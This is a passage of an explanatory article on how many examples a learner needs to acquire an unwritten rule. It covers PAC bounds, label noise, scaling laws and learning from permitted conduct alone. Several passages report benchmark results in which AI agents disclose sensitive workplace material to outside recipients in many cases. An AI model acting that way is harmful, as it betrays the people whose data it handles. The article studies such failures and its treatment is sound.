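# How many examples it takes to learn an unwritten rule reliably

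## What counts as learning an unwritten rule

An unwritten rule is one that people follow, and expect newcomers to follow, although nobody has written it down. Families, workplaces, sports and professions all rely partly on such rules, and newcomers work them out from what others do, prefer or object to. The newcomer may be a child, a new employee, a robot or a software agent, meaning a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as email. How many examples a learner needs before others can rely on it is a statistical question, known in machine learning theory as sample complexity. The answer depends heavily on what "rule", "example" and "reliably" mean.

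### Rules, written and unwritten

A rule divides the possible actions in each situation into permitted and forbidden ones, and an agent can still take the forbidden ones. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on this distinction. Its motivating example is a new care home worker's first day, when they have to find out where to walk without disturbing residents, when they may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. In the simulation, a newcomer moves around a café or a shop drawn as a grid. The simulation doesn't block forbidden moves, but it marks anyone who makes one with a red cross.

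Knowing the written rules of a game doesn't amount to knowing its unwritten ones. In February 1981 New Zealand's cricketers needed six runs from the last ball to tie a match with Australia. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground, which made a six impossible. Officials held that the rules allowed it, so a learner who had only memorised the rulebook would have seen nothing wrong, but the uproar drew in the Australian prime minister. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, cite the episode as a breach of an unwritten rule that clashed with the written ones.

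Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many unwritten rules are hard to write down because they change with time and context, and experts know them from experience. Their example is the gap between cars when one merges onto a highway, which can be short in slow, dense traffic but must be longer at speed or in bad weather. Most drivers could not state a formula for the gap, but they keep a suitable one and so can supply examples.

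Whatever a teacher says or shows, some new case will fall outside it, which *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) calls the underdetermination problem. To have learned a rule, a learner must therefore sort new situations correctly as well as reproduce its examples. Li and colleagues test this by freezing a model's belief about the rule after 200 steps of interaction, then placing the model among people in new positions, on familiar and unfamiliar floor plans. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, finished its tasks without a violation in 55.3% of episodes on familiar plans and 51.3% on unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0% on familiar plans, but 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in learning the rule rather than obeying it.

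### An office agent with one rule

An agent that handles a firm's correspondence might have an unwritten rule never to forward a customer's message outside the firm. Most of its tasks, such as booking a room, looking up a file or drafting a reply, give it no occasion to break the rule. Occasionally, though, an outside contractor asks for the background to a complaint, and forwarding the customer's email would answer the question well.

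Such a situation, in which the rule applies and the agent could break it, is an exposure. Three numbers describe how exposures arise and what happens in them:

- The exposure frequency, q, is the share of ordinary tasks that contain an exposure. For the office agent it is 1/200.
- The temptation, t, is the chance that an agent without the rule would break it when exposed. Here it is 1/5.
- The expected breach frequency, p, is q times t, the share of all tasks in which an agent without the rule would break it. Here it is 1/1,000.

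These values are invented but not outlandish. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of agent actions in a sample of nearly a million appeared irreversible (emailing a customer, for example). That figure counts single actions, and a task may contain dozens of them. Most irreversible actions also break no rule, so the figure supports only the general idea that the moments that matter are rare.

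The evidence on temptation comes from settings closer to the office. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated workplace tasks in which the agent retrieves both material the recipient needs and material the recipient should not see. When the recipient was outside the organisation, the nine models disclosed something sensitive in 8% to 46% of cases, a range that includes 1/5. Newer agents do not obviously do better. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) withheld the governing rules from the agents and found leaks in 32.5% to 94.4% of 936 tasks, depending on the agent. However, it kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked, so its figures would overstate the temptation in an average exposure.

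### Policy, trajectory and reward

Much of the research on learning rules uses terms from reinforcement learning, which trains agents by scoring their attempts. A policy specifies which action an agent takes in each situation, or the probability that it takes each one. The probabilities matter because an agent may act differently each time it tries the same task. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, leaked in 32.5% of Guo and colleagues' tasks when it tried each once, and leaked at least once in 46.0% of them when it tried each five times. A trajectory is the ordered record of the situations and actions in one whole task. Reward is a number that scores how well an action or outcome serves the agent's aim, and an agent that keeps a rule seeks as much reward as the permitted actions allow.

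A rule therefore differs from a low reward. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two routes, a short one worth 10 points and a detour worth 9, where the expert always takes the detour. One learner concludes that a spot on the short route is forbidden. Another concludes that passing the spot loses, say, 1.5 points. Both imitate the expert perfectly. But if the detour is worth only 8 points elsewhere, the second learner takes the short route, since 10 minus 1.5 is more than 8, while the first still takes the detour. Similarly, if the office agent has learned only that forwarding a customer's message carries a penalty, it will forward the message when a request is urgent enough.

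### What each kind of example reveals

A labelled case consists of a situation, an action and a verdict. "Sending this complaint to the contractor is forbidden" is one example, and "sending this supplier's invoice to the outside accountant is permitted" is another. Labels are the only kind of evidence that marks an action as forbidden outright. They are also hard to collect, because someone has to judge each case or the learner has to make a mistake in front of someone who objects.

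A demonstration is a record of what someone who keeps the rule did, in one situation or through one whole task. It shows that the action taken was permitted. It shows much less about the actions not taken: an employee who did not forward the complaint may have been keeping the rule, or may just have had no reason to forward it. (Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer prohibitions from what a purposeful agent avoids.)

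A comparison is a judgement that one of two actions or outputs is better than the other. It does not show whether either one breaks a rule, since both may be permitted or both forbidden. A correction has a similar limit. When someone replaces part of what the learner did, this shows that the replacement is better and roughly where the fault was, but the fault may have been clumsy wording rather than a broken rule.

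*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats comparisons, demonstrations and corrections alike as choices from a set of options. The learner looks for the reward that would make the observed choices likely. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* to examine how far each kind of evidence narrows the possible rewards. With five examples of each kind in one simulated environment, demonstrations left the fewest candidate rewards, because the analysis treats a demonstration as a choice over every alternative at once, while a comparison covers only one pair. With unlimited examples, comparisons left the fewest. Both results are about rewards and assume that people choose without error, so they apply only loosely to prohibitions.

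A learner may not use all the information in its examples. In NormGym, the newcomer sees labels (red crosses) and demonstrations (other people's unpunished moves). Li and colleagues found that the models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other people's, and hardly at all after watching others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that nobody could move within six squares of a member of another group. It saw 173 such moves go unpunished but changed its mind only after being penalized for a move of its own. Human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience. The number of examples needed therefore depends on both the rule and the learner.

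### Counting examples

A learner chooses among a set of candidate rules, called its hypothesis class. For the office agent, the class might contain "never forward a customer's message outside the firm", "never forward anything outside the firm", "never forward attachments outside the firm" and "forward whatever you like". If an employee forwards a supplier's invoice to the outside accountant, that example rules out "never forward anything outside the firm". The class must be limited for learning to work. If it included every possible way of dividing actions into permitted and forbidden, then for any action missing from the examples, as many of the remaining candidates would forbid it as permit it.

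A learner may also happen to draw unrepresentative examples, so a guarantee has two tolerances. ε (epsilon) is the largest acceptable error, and δ (delta) is the acceptable chance that an unlucky draw leaves the learner with a larger one. The sample complexity is the number of examples, N, that suffices for error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε is 1%, δ is 5%, and a hundred firms each train an agent on their own N examples, one should expect at least 95 of those agents to have an error of 1% or less.

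### Two meanings of "reliably"

A 1% error rate can mean 1% of exposures or 1% of all tasks. The violation rate is the share of exposures in which the learner breaks the rule, and the overall violation rate is the share of all tasks in which it does so. With at most one exposure per task, the overall rate is q times the violation rate. For the office agent, the two rates differ greatly.

| Office agent | Violation rate | Overall violation rate | Expected breaches in 1,000,000 tasks |
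|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule at every exposure | 100% | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| Has never learned the rule | 20% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Breaks the rule at 1 exposure in 100 | 1% | 0.005% | 50 |

An agent that forwards the customer's message at every opportunity breaks the rule in only 0.5% of its tasks. If ε = 1% refers to the overall rate, measured across all tasks, this agent passes without needing any examples. If ε = 1% refers to the violation rate, measured only across tasks where the agent could forward the message, it may break the rule in at most 1 of every 20,000 tasks overall.

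Published measures use both readings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the overall reading, defining compliance as the fraction of tasks without violations. It leaves safety out of its combined reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Guo and colleagues' leak rates are closer to violation rates, since every task in their collection includes something that could be leaked.

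A firm needs the overall violation rate to predict its leaks per year, but that rate is a poor measure of learning because it depends on the workplace as much as on the agent. If the worst agent in the table moved to a complaints desk, where half the tasks contain an exposure, its overall violation rate would rise from 0.5% to 50% with no change in its policy.

### Two errors, two kinds of learner

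An agent could bring its violation rate to zero by never sending anything to anyone, but it would then constantly make false prohibitions. A false prohibition is the error of treating a permitted action as forbidden, such as withholding the invoice from the accountant.

Fu and colleagues' results suggest that real models make both errors. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed sensitive material in 15.8% of cases, the lowest rate of the nine models, but passed on only 53% of what the recipient needed. Grok-3 passed on 95% but disclosed sensitive material in 50.9% of cases. Some of DeepSeek-R1's omissions may be plain failures to find or include the material, so the 53% figure does not measure false prohibition alone. The trade-off also varies between models. GPT-4o passed on 87% and disclosed sensitive material in 21.3% of cases. Across the models, the correlation between the share of needed material passed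 on and the rate of sensitive disclosure was a modest 0.39.

The kind of error a learner starts with depends on how it treats cases its examples don't settle. A cautious learner assumes these cases are forbidden. Before its first example it does nothing, so it has no violations but many false prohibitions. A permissive learner assumes these cases are permitted, so it starts with violations but no false prohibitions.

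People can treat unmentioned actions as permitted or as forbidden by default, depending on how someone teaches them the rules. Stegall and colleagues told 40 adults that the mice on a farm may visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and told another 40 that the mice must not visit them. Then they asked both groups about a green barn, which neither set of rules had mentioned. On a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible), the average answer was 1.93 after the two permissions and 5.74 after the two prohibitions.

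An algorithm's built-in defaults affect which mistakes it makes while learning a rule. The cautious method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) accepts only policies that amount to mixtures of demonstrated safe ones. Such mixtures are always safe under the kind of limit the paper studies, a cap on the expected total of some cost. With exact knowledge of the demonstrated behaviour, the method therefore never accepts an unsafe policy, but it initially rejects some safe ones. Additional varied demonstrations reduce that error. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) provides the reverse guarantee. Its method identifies part of what is forbidden, so everything it prohibits is in fact forbidden, and its remaining mistakes are to allow behaviour that breaks the rule.

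The same examples can therefore reduce different errors in different learners. If both kinds of learner see a thousand labelled emails, the permitted ones correct the cautious learner's false prohibitions, and the forbidden ones correct the permissive learner's false permissions. Each learner gains nothing from the other emails, because they confirm what it already assumed. If both see a thousand demonstrations instead, the cautious learner still improves, but a permissive learner that infers nothing from what the demonstrations omit will forward the next customer's message as readily as before.

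## How fast error falls when examples are labelled

Learning is easiest when the examples include both permitted and forbidden actions and every label is correct. Suppose a firm collects cases in which its office agent could have sent a message outside the firm, and an experienced employee marks each one as permitted or forbidden. The agent chooses a candidate rule that agrees with all the labels. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the standard theory for this situation, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. "Approximately" refers to the tolerance ε and "probably" to the tolerance δ.

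In this theory, error is the chance that the learned rule misclassifies a new case from the same source as the examples. It counts both violations and false prohibitions, so error, like the overall violation rate, can be low even when the violation rate is high among cases the unwritten rule forbids.

### A finite list of candidate rules

When the hypothesis class is a finite list, a short proof in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a number of examples that is always enough. In the proof, |H| is the number of candidate rules, and a rule is bad if its error is greater than ε.

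1. A bad rule agrees with the label on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. It agrees with N independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN).
3. The list contains fewer than |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all N examples is less than |H| × e^(−εN).
4. Setting that chance to at most δ and solving for N gives the bound:

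N ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If the office agent has 1,000 candidate rules, with ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives (6.91 + 3.00) / 0.01, or 991 examples.

The number of examples needed depends much more on the target error than on the number of candidate rules. Halving the error from 1% to 0.5% doubles the number of examples, to 1,981. At 1% error, making the list a thousand times longer, to a million candidates, adds only about 7/ε examples, for a total of 1,682. A few hundred more examples are enough for the longer list because each random example has the same chance of ruling out any given bad rule, so the expected number of bad rules left shrinks by a constant factor with each example.

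A learner needs few labelled examples if it only has to be right most of the time. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who learns to spot smugglers by searching every traveller for a while, and who will settle for being right 80% of the time. If the official is considering 1,000 candidate rules and wants to be 98% sure of reaching that standard, 55 searches are enough.

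The calculation applies only if the examples are drawn independently and at random from the same mix of cases the learner will face later. A thousand examples from the billing desk, for instance, do not guarantee that the learner will be accurate on cases from the complaints desk.

### Infinitely many candidates

Many unwritten rules involve a quantity that can take any value, such as the gap a driver leaves when merging. There are then infinitely many candidate rules, so the formula above gives no finite answer, but the learner may still need only a modest number of examples. Blumer and colleagues illustrate this with the idea of a man of "medium build", whose height and weight each lie between two limits. On a chart of height against weight, the true rule is a rectangle. The learner sees a sample of men with correct labels and draws the smallest rectangle that contains everyone labelled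 "medium".

That rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the learner can make mistakes only in the gap between them. Along the inside of each side of the true rectangle is a strip that holds a share ε/4 of all men. If the sample includes at least one man from every strip, the error is at most ε. The chance that N examples miss at least one strip is at most 4e^(−εN/4), so (4/ε) × ln(4/δ) examples are enough. For ε = 1% and δ = 5% that is 1,753 examples, even though there are infinitely many possible rectangles.

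The general theory replaces the number of candidates with a measure of how flexible they are. Take an unwritten rule about when employees may call customers, and let each candidate permit calls between one start time and one end time. Some candidates permit both 10:00 and 15:00, some permit neither, some permit only 10:00, and some permit only 15:00. The class of candidates can therefore fit every possible labelling of the two times, and theorists say that it shatters them. It can't shatter any set of three times, because a candidate that permits the earliest and the latest also permits the middle one. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of cases that a class shatters. For calling hours d is 2, and for the rectangles it is 4. A list of 1,000 rules has a VC dimension of at most 9, since shattering ten cases would take 1,024 different rules.

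Blumer and colleagues proved that PAC learning is possible exactly when d is finite. If a rule could permit calls in any number of separate periods, d would be infinite and no number of examples would give a guarantee for every source. When d is finite, any learner that chooses a rule consistent with its examples succeeds with this many:

N = the larger of (4/ε) × log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) × log₂(13/ε)

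The formula is loose. For the medium-build rectangles it gives 33,102 examples, about 19 times what the direct argument needs.

Lower bounds give a number of examples below which no learner can be reliable. Suppose two candidate rules differ on only one kind of case, which comes up 1% of the time. Until it comes up, nobody can tell which rule is right, and the chance of never having seen it drops to 5% only after about 300 examples. Blumer and colleagues used this argument to show that every learner needs at least roughly (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) examples for any class that isn't trivial.

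Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, added a lower bound of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, which grows with flexibility and holds for small ε and δ. Their proof uses a source of examples designed to make learning hard. One uninformative case comes up with probability 1 − 8ε (92% of the time if ε is 1%), and d − 1 other cases share the remaining probability equally. After (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, a learner has drawn one of these rarer cases only about (d − 1)/4 times, so it has probably missed at least half of them. The class allows any combination of labels on the missing cases, so even a learner with unlimited computing power has to guess. It gets half of them wrong on average, which gives an average error of at least 2ε.

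For decades, the best upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed differed by a logarithmic factor. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) closed the gap with an algorithm that trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. The optimal number of examples is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant. Hanneke's algorithm is too cumbersome for most practical use, but *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) proved that bagging, a textbook method from the 1990s that takes a vote among classifiers trained on random subsamples, does equally well. When the labels are correct and the class contains the true rule, the guaranteed error therefore falls in proportion to 1/N.

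### Wrong labels and missing rules

A learner that requires a rule to fit every example can fail because of one wrong label, since there may be no candidate that does. Angluin and Laird instead choose the candidate with the fewest disagreements. Suppose the employee who labels the cases makes random mistakes at a rate η (eta) of less than one half. The true rule then disagrees with a share η of the labels, while a bad rule disagrees with at least η + ε(1 − 2η). If η is 10% and ε is 1%, the learner has to distinguish a disagreement rate of 10% from one of 10.8%.

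Telling two close rates apart takes many examples. Random fluctuations in an observed rate shrink only as 1/√N, so halving the gap quadruples the number of examples needed, and that number grows as 1/ε². By Angluin and Laird's argument, (2/s²) × ln(2|H|/δ) examples are enough, where s is the gap between the rates. For 1,000 candidates and the rates above, that is about 331,000 examples, compared with 991 with clean labels.

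This figure is probably far too high for an employee who makes occasional slips. Massart and Nédélec (2006) found in *Risk bounds for statistical learning* that if every label is more likely to be right than wrong by some fixed margin, the error still falls roughly as 1/N, with a larger constant. The number of examples needed grows as 1/ε² when some labels are close to coin flips. That could happen at the firm if experienced employees disagreed about whether a supplier who also buys from the firm counts as a customer.

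Deliberate errors do more damage than random ones. Angluin and Laird cite a 1987 result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that, for a very wide range of classes, no learner can reach an error of ε if an adversary controls a share ε or more of the examples. Someone who could tamper with 1% of the firm's cases could therefore prevent a learner from reaching a 1% error.

The number of examples needed can also rise when the labels are correct but the class lacks the true rule. Suppose the true rule lets employees forward customers' messages to the firm's outside lawyer, but none of the agent's candidates includes that exception. Even the best candidate then has some error, τ (tau). A learner that chooses only from these candidates can't get below τ however many examples it sees, so the theory's bounds cover only how quickly it comes within ε of τ.

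In *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) showed that the error above τ is of order √(τD/N) + D/N, ignoring logarithmic factors, where D = d + ln(1/δ). If τ is no larger than ε, the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε, as before. If τ is larger, the learner needs about τ/ε times as many. For example, when τ is 10%, getting within 1 percentage point of it takes about ten times as many examples as the clean case needs for the same tolerance, and getting within 0.1 points takes about a hundred times as many.

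Those bounds cover the worst mixture of noise and missing rules. The labels in the lawyer example are perfectly consistent, which sometimes reduces the number of examples needed. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, show that this number depends on K, the largest number of distinct cases on which two candidates disagree. If K is infinite, the number of examples needed can still reach 1/ε². If K is finite, it stays near K^(1/3)/ε for a simple class, where the earlier bound was K/ε. A K of 1,000 therefore multiplies the number by about 10 instead of 1,000. Their method stores the label of every case it has seen and applies the best candidate to the rest. The office agent could keep a list of past verdicts, but the list would help only with cases that recur exactly.

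### One rule in one workplace

All these numbers are for the worst possible source of examples, which may be different for each N. A firm has one stream of cases and one true rule. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) therefore studied how error falls as N grows (the learning curve) for each fixed source separately. It proved that with correct labels, the best possible rate for any class of at least three rules is either exponential, 1/N, or arbitrarily slow.

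Error can fall exponentially whenever the list of candidate rules is finite. Suppose every wrong rule among the office agent's 1,000 candidates errs in at least 5% of cases. The chance that any wrong rule fits all N examples is at most 1,000 × 0.95^N, which is 3.5% after 200 examples and about one in 800,000 after 400. Once all the wrong rules have been eliminated, the error is zero. The worst-case formula, with δ at 5%, still gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the error after 400 examples.

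However, an exponential fall can take a long time to start. If one wrong candidate differs from the true rule in only 1 case in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000 examples to be 95% sure of ruling it out. Universal learning theory allows for this because its constants depend on the source, but the firm doesn't know those constants in advance.

A small change in the class of possible rules can change how fast error falls. For example, the rule might be a limit on discounts. If discounts come in whole pounds, a single forbidden discount leaves finitely many possible limits, and the error falls exponentially. If the limit can be any amount, there is always another possible limit between the largest discount known to be permitted and the smallest known to be forbidden. More examples narrow that gap, but Bousquet and colleagues show that no learner's error can fall faster than 1/N for every source.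 In general, an exponential rate is possible unless an opponent could keep naming new cases for ever, with both verdicts still possible each time, whatever the earlier verdicts were.

The arbitrarily slow rate applies when the class contains every possible rule. A suitable learner's error will still approach zero eventually, but for any learner and any rate, however slow, there is a source on which that learner's error falls more slowly.

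*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the theory to noisy labels and to cases where the true rule is not among the candidates. Error is then measured as the excess over the best candidate's error. It still falls exponentially for a finite list of candidates. For an infinite class, the rate is just short of exponential, slightly faster than 1/√N, or arbitrarily slow. The worst-case rate in this setting is 1/√N, equivalent to needing on the order of 1/ε² examples, so in the long run noise harms learning on a fixed problem less than the worst-case theory suggests. Choosing the candidate that disagrees with the fewest examples can do worse than the best method. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) reports that the error of this simple method can fall exponentially, faster than 1/√N, or arbitrarily slowly, but not at the rate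 just short of exponential. Bousquet and colleagues found that, even with correct labels, there are classes for which the best learner's error falls exponentially while some learners using the simple method improve arbitrarily slowly.

Ideally, a firm's error would be capped in the worst case and would also fall quickly in the firm's own case. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, found a method that does both for finite classes, in problems where the learner predicts a number instead of a verdict. They proved that for countably infinite classes, a learner must give up some of one to get more of the other.

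### Measured curves of neural networks

The measured learning curves of neural networks usually follow a power law. Their test loss, which measures how far off their predictions are on new data, falls in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of training examples and α is a positive constant. A smaller α means slower progress, and the differences are large.

| How error falls | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
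|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, as e^(−cN) | 0.7/c more examples | 2.3/c more examples |
| As 1/N | 2 times as much | 10 times as much |
| As 1/√N | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| As N^(−0.1) | 1,024 times as much | 10 billion times as much |

Power laws turn up in very different kinds of data. *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) reports them in training sets of up to 28,672 examples, for every network design tested. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) reports one in networks that approximate physical amplitudes, where only the smallest networks stopped improving as data grew. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks on random walks and fitted both a power law and an exponential curve to the fall in loss as data grew. The best exponential curve had 24 times the mean squared error of the power law.

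The exponent is much less dependable than the general shape. In the regression experiments, it varied with the network's depth and tended to rise with the network's size. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that it can also depend on how researchers prepare the data and how the network learns, so a firm can't safely use an exponent from someone else's system.

There is also no agreed explanation for the power law. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists both its cause and the value of the exponent as open questions. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates the law to two measurable properties of language, and other researchers attribute it to a long tail of rare patterns in the data. But Barkeshli and colleagues found that error still followed a power law when networks were trained on random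 walks that contained none, so power-law structure in the data can't fully explain it.

*LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves from many classification datasets, contains more irregular curves than earlier work had suggested, including some where error rises as data is added. In the mathematical model of learning in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), performance can get worse with experience only if the learner forgets. The paper also describes "broken" power laws, whose exponent changes at a certain scale. Extending a curve from its first few points is therefore risky, even when those points lie on a line.

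The power laws are compatible with the exponential rates of universal learning theory because they describe different quantities. The theory describes a well-chosen learner's error on one problem as N grows without limit, whereas the power laws describe average loss over many predictions, within the range of N that researchers have tried. Average loss can fall smoothly even when the learner acquires separate skills at quite different times. A firm that fitted a power law to its office agent's overall loss could not use it to predict how often the agent would forward a customer's message. The agent might have learned the rule for forwarding messages in the first few hundred examples, or might not have started learning it.

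## Learning a prohibition from permitted conduct alone

People who follow a rule leave few examples of breaking it. A firm's archive of mail sent outside the company may hold tens of thousands of permitted messages and no forbidden ones, and nobody records the messages that staff decided not to send. An office agent that learns from this archive sees only permitted messages. Theorists call this learning from positive examples, where a positive example is a case the rule permits. The examples are drawn at random from the permitted cases, but the learner's error is measured on all the cases it will meet, including forbidden ones.

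The idea of learning from permitted cases alone is as old as PAC learning. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that the learner in Valiant's 1984 paper received only positive examples, could also ask about cases it chose itself, and was never to permit a forbidden one. Valiant thought it reasonable to discuss the distribution of elephants' attributes, but added that "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants".

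A learner given examples of both permitted and forbidden conduct can choose any candidate rule that fits them all. This strategy fails when all the examples are permitted, because a rule like "Forward whatever you like" permits everything, and no permitted example can contradict it.

### Permitting only what every candidate permits

The closure method avoids this problem. The learner keeps every candidate rule that permits all the examples, then permits an action only if all the remaining rules permit it. The permitted actions are the intersection of those rules' permitted sets, called the closure of the examples.

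The office agent from earlier has four candidate rules, which forbid forwarding customers' messages, attachments, everything or nothing. Before its first example, it forwards nothing outside, because one candidate forbids that entirely. Then an employee forwards a supplier's plain-text query to the outside accountant, which rules out "never forward anything". Another employee forwards an invoice as an attachment, which rules out "never forward attachments". The two remaining candidates differ only on customers' messages, so the agent has learned from two permitted examples to forward anything except those.

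The true rule permits every example, so it always remains a candidate, and the closure can't include anything the true rule forbids. A learner that follows the closure therefore has a violation rate of zero from the start, and its only errors are false prohibitions. No learner can permit more and keep that guarantee because, as Hanneke and colleagues explain, for each action outside the closure, at least one remaining candidate forbids it, and that candidate might be the true rule.

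The guarantee assumes that the true rule is one of the candidates and that nobody broke it in the examples. If staff may forward customers' messages to the outside lawyer and no candidate includes that exception, the first message forwarded to the lawyer rules out "never forward a customer's message outside the firm". That leaves only "forward whatever you like", so the agent permits all forwarding. One employee carelessly forwarding a complaint to a contractor would have the same effect.

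To be useful, the learner must also wrongly prohibit less as it sees more examples. The rectangle learner in the previous section does this with the closure method, drawing the smallest rectangle around the men labelled "medium build" and ignoring the others. The same 1,753 examples, now all of men of medium build, are enough to be 95% sure of wrongly excluding at most 1% of such men. The method works because the overlap of any number of rectangles is another rectangle, so the learner still has only four sides to locate.

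Checklists have the same property. Suppose each email has 20 yes-or-no features, and the true rule permits an email if certain features are present and certain others absent. The learner starts by requiring every later email to match the first permitted one on all 20 features, then drops each requirement that a later permitted email fails to meet. "Contains no customer's message" stays on the list because every permitted email meets it. "Is not in French" also stays until a permitted email is in French. There are about 3.5 billion possible checklists, since the rule can require, exclude or ignore each feature, but by the formula for finite lists, only 2,497 permitted emails are needed (again with ε at 1% and δ at 5%).

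Rectangles and checklists are both intersection-closed classes, a term used in *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) and much earlier work. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proved that for all such classes the closure method needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension. No method can improve on this rate even with both permitted and forbidden examples, so learning from permitted examples alone increases the number needed by at most a constant factor. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies the method to programs that check AI reasoning, for the case where no examples of faulty reasoning are available.

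### Why half-planes can't be learned this way

Many unwritten rules trade one quantity off against another. Sales staff might give bigger discounts to customers who pay sooner. On a chart of discount against days to pay, a straight line could separate the permitted deals from the forbidden ones. Each candidate rule permits everything on one side of a line, a region called a half-plane. Half-planes have a VC dimension of only 3, so they are easy to learn from examples of both permitted and forbidden deals, but no finite number of permitted examples alone is enough to learn them reliably.

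The closure of a set of points is now their convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around them. Suppose the permitted deals are m evenly spaced points on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of these points from the others, so for every point that has not yet appeared, some remaining candidate forbids it. After N examples, the closure includes at most N of the m points. If m is 100 times N, the learner wrongly forbids at least 99% of the permitted deals. We can choose such an m for every N, so no N is large enough for every source of examples.

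A bolder learner could permit points it has not seen. Suppose that, at a firm that permits the whole circle, it reaches an error of at most 1% with 95% probability. A second firm forbids only one point, p, and half of all the deals its staff consider are at p. The permitted examples there come evenly from the other m − 1 points. If m is 100 times N, a sample from the whole circle would probably miss p too, so the learner can't tell the two firms apart. For at least one choice of p, it will permit p with a probability of about 93%, and so misjudge half of all deals.

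Avoiding just one kind of error is easy. The closure method produces no violations, and permitting everything produces no false prohibitions. But for half-planes, no learner can keep both errors small for every source.

Real data may be easier to learn from than points on a circle, where every permitted case is extreme in its own direction. In a University of Oxford exercise, students must show that the convex hull of the positive examples learns convex shapes in a square when cases are spread evenly over the square, even though this class of shapes has infinite VC dimension. The hull then misses only a thin margin of the permitted region, because the examples are spread throughout it.

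### Which classes can be learned

A class is learnable from positive examples alone exactly when the set of all shapes formed by intersecting finitely many of its members has a finite VC dimension. This dimension stays at 4 for rectangles but has no limit for half-planes. Teaching notes from TU Graz show that triangles, which are intersections of three half-planes, have a VC dimension of 7. Polygons with more sides have higher dimensions.

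B. K. Natarajan first studied a stricter version of the problem in 1987, in which the learner must never permit a forbidden case and must output a rule from the class itself. Between 1989 and 1995, Gereb-Graus, Shvaytser and Kivinen extended the theory to learners that may output any rule. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) describes these results as largely negative, because almost no interesting class meets the condition for learnability.

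Even a very simple rule can be hard to learn from permitted conduct alone. Suppose staff may write to any outside address except, possibly, one. The class of such rules has a VC dimension of 1, but intersecting them can produce rules that forbid any number of addresses. The closure therefore contains only the addresses that staff have already used. With 1,000 addresses used equally often, the learner needs about 4,600 emails before it permits 99% of them. If the number of addresses is unlimited, no number of emails is enough.

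Letting the learner ask questions helps with some of these classes. Hanneke and colleagues show that half-planes become learnable, still without any violations, if the learner can also ask whether chosen cases are permitted. It works as follows:

1. The learner draws the convex hull of its examples.
2. At one corner of the hull, it extends the two edges that meet there and adds a third line to form a triangle around the whole hull.
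3. It asks whether the triangle's three corners are permitted. If they are, everything inside is too, because a half-plane that contains three points contains the triangle between them.
4. If any answer is no, it tries the next corner of the hull. The corner nearest to the true boundary always gives a triangle that passes.

The learner always outputs a triangle, so it needs only enough examples for a class of dimension 7. Letting it ask the same kind of questions does not make the rule about a single forbidden address learnable, because each question checks one address and an unlimited number remain.

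### When the answer must be one of the candidates

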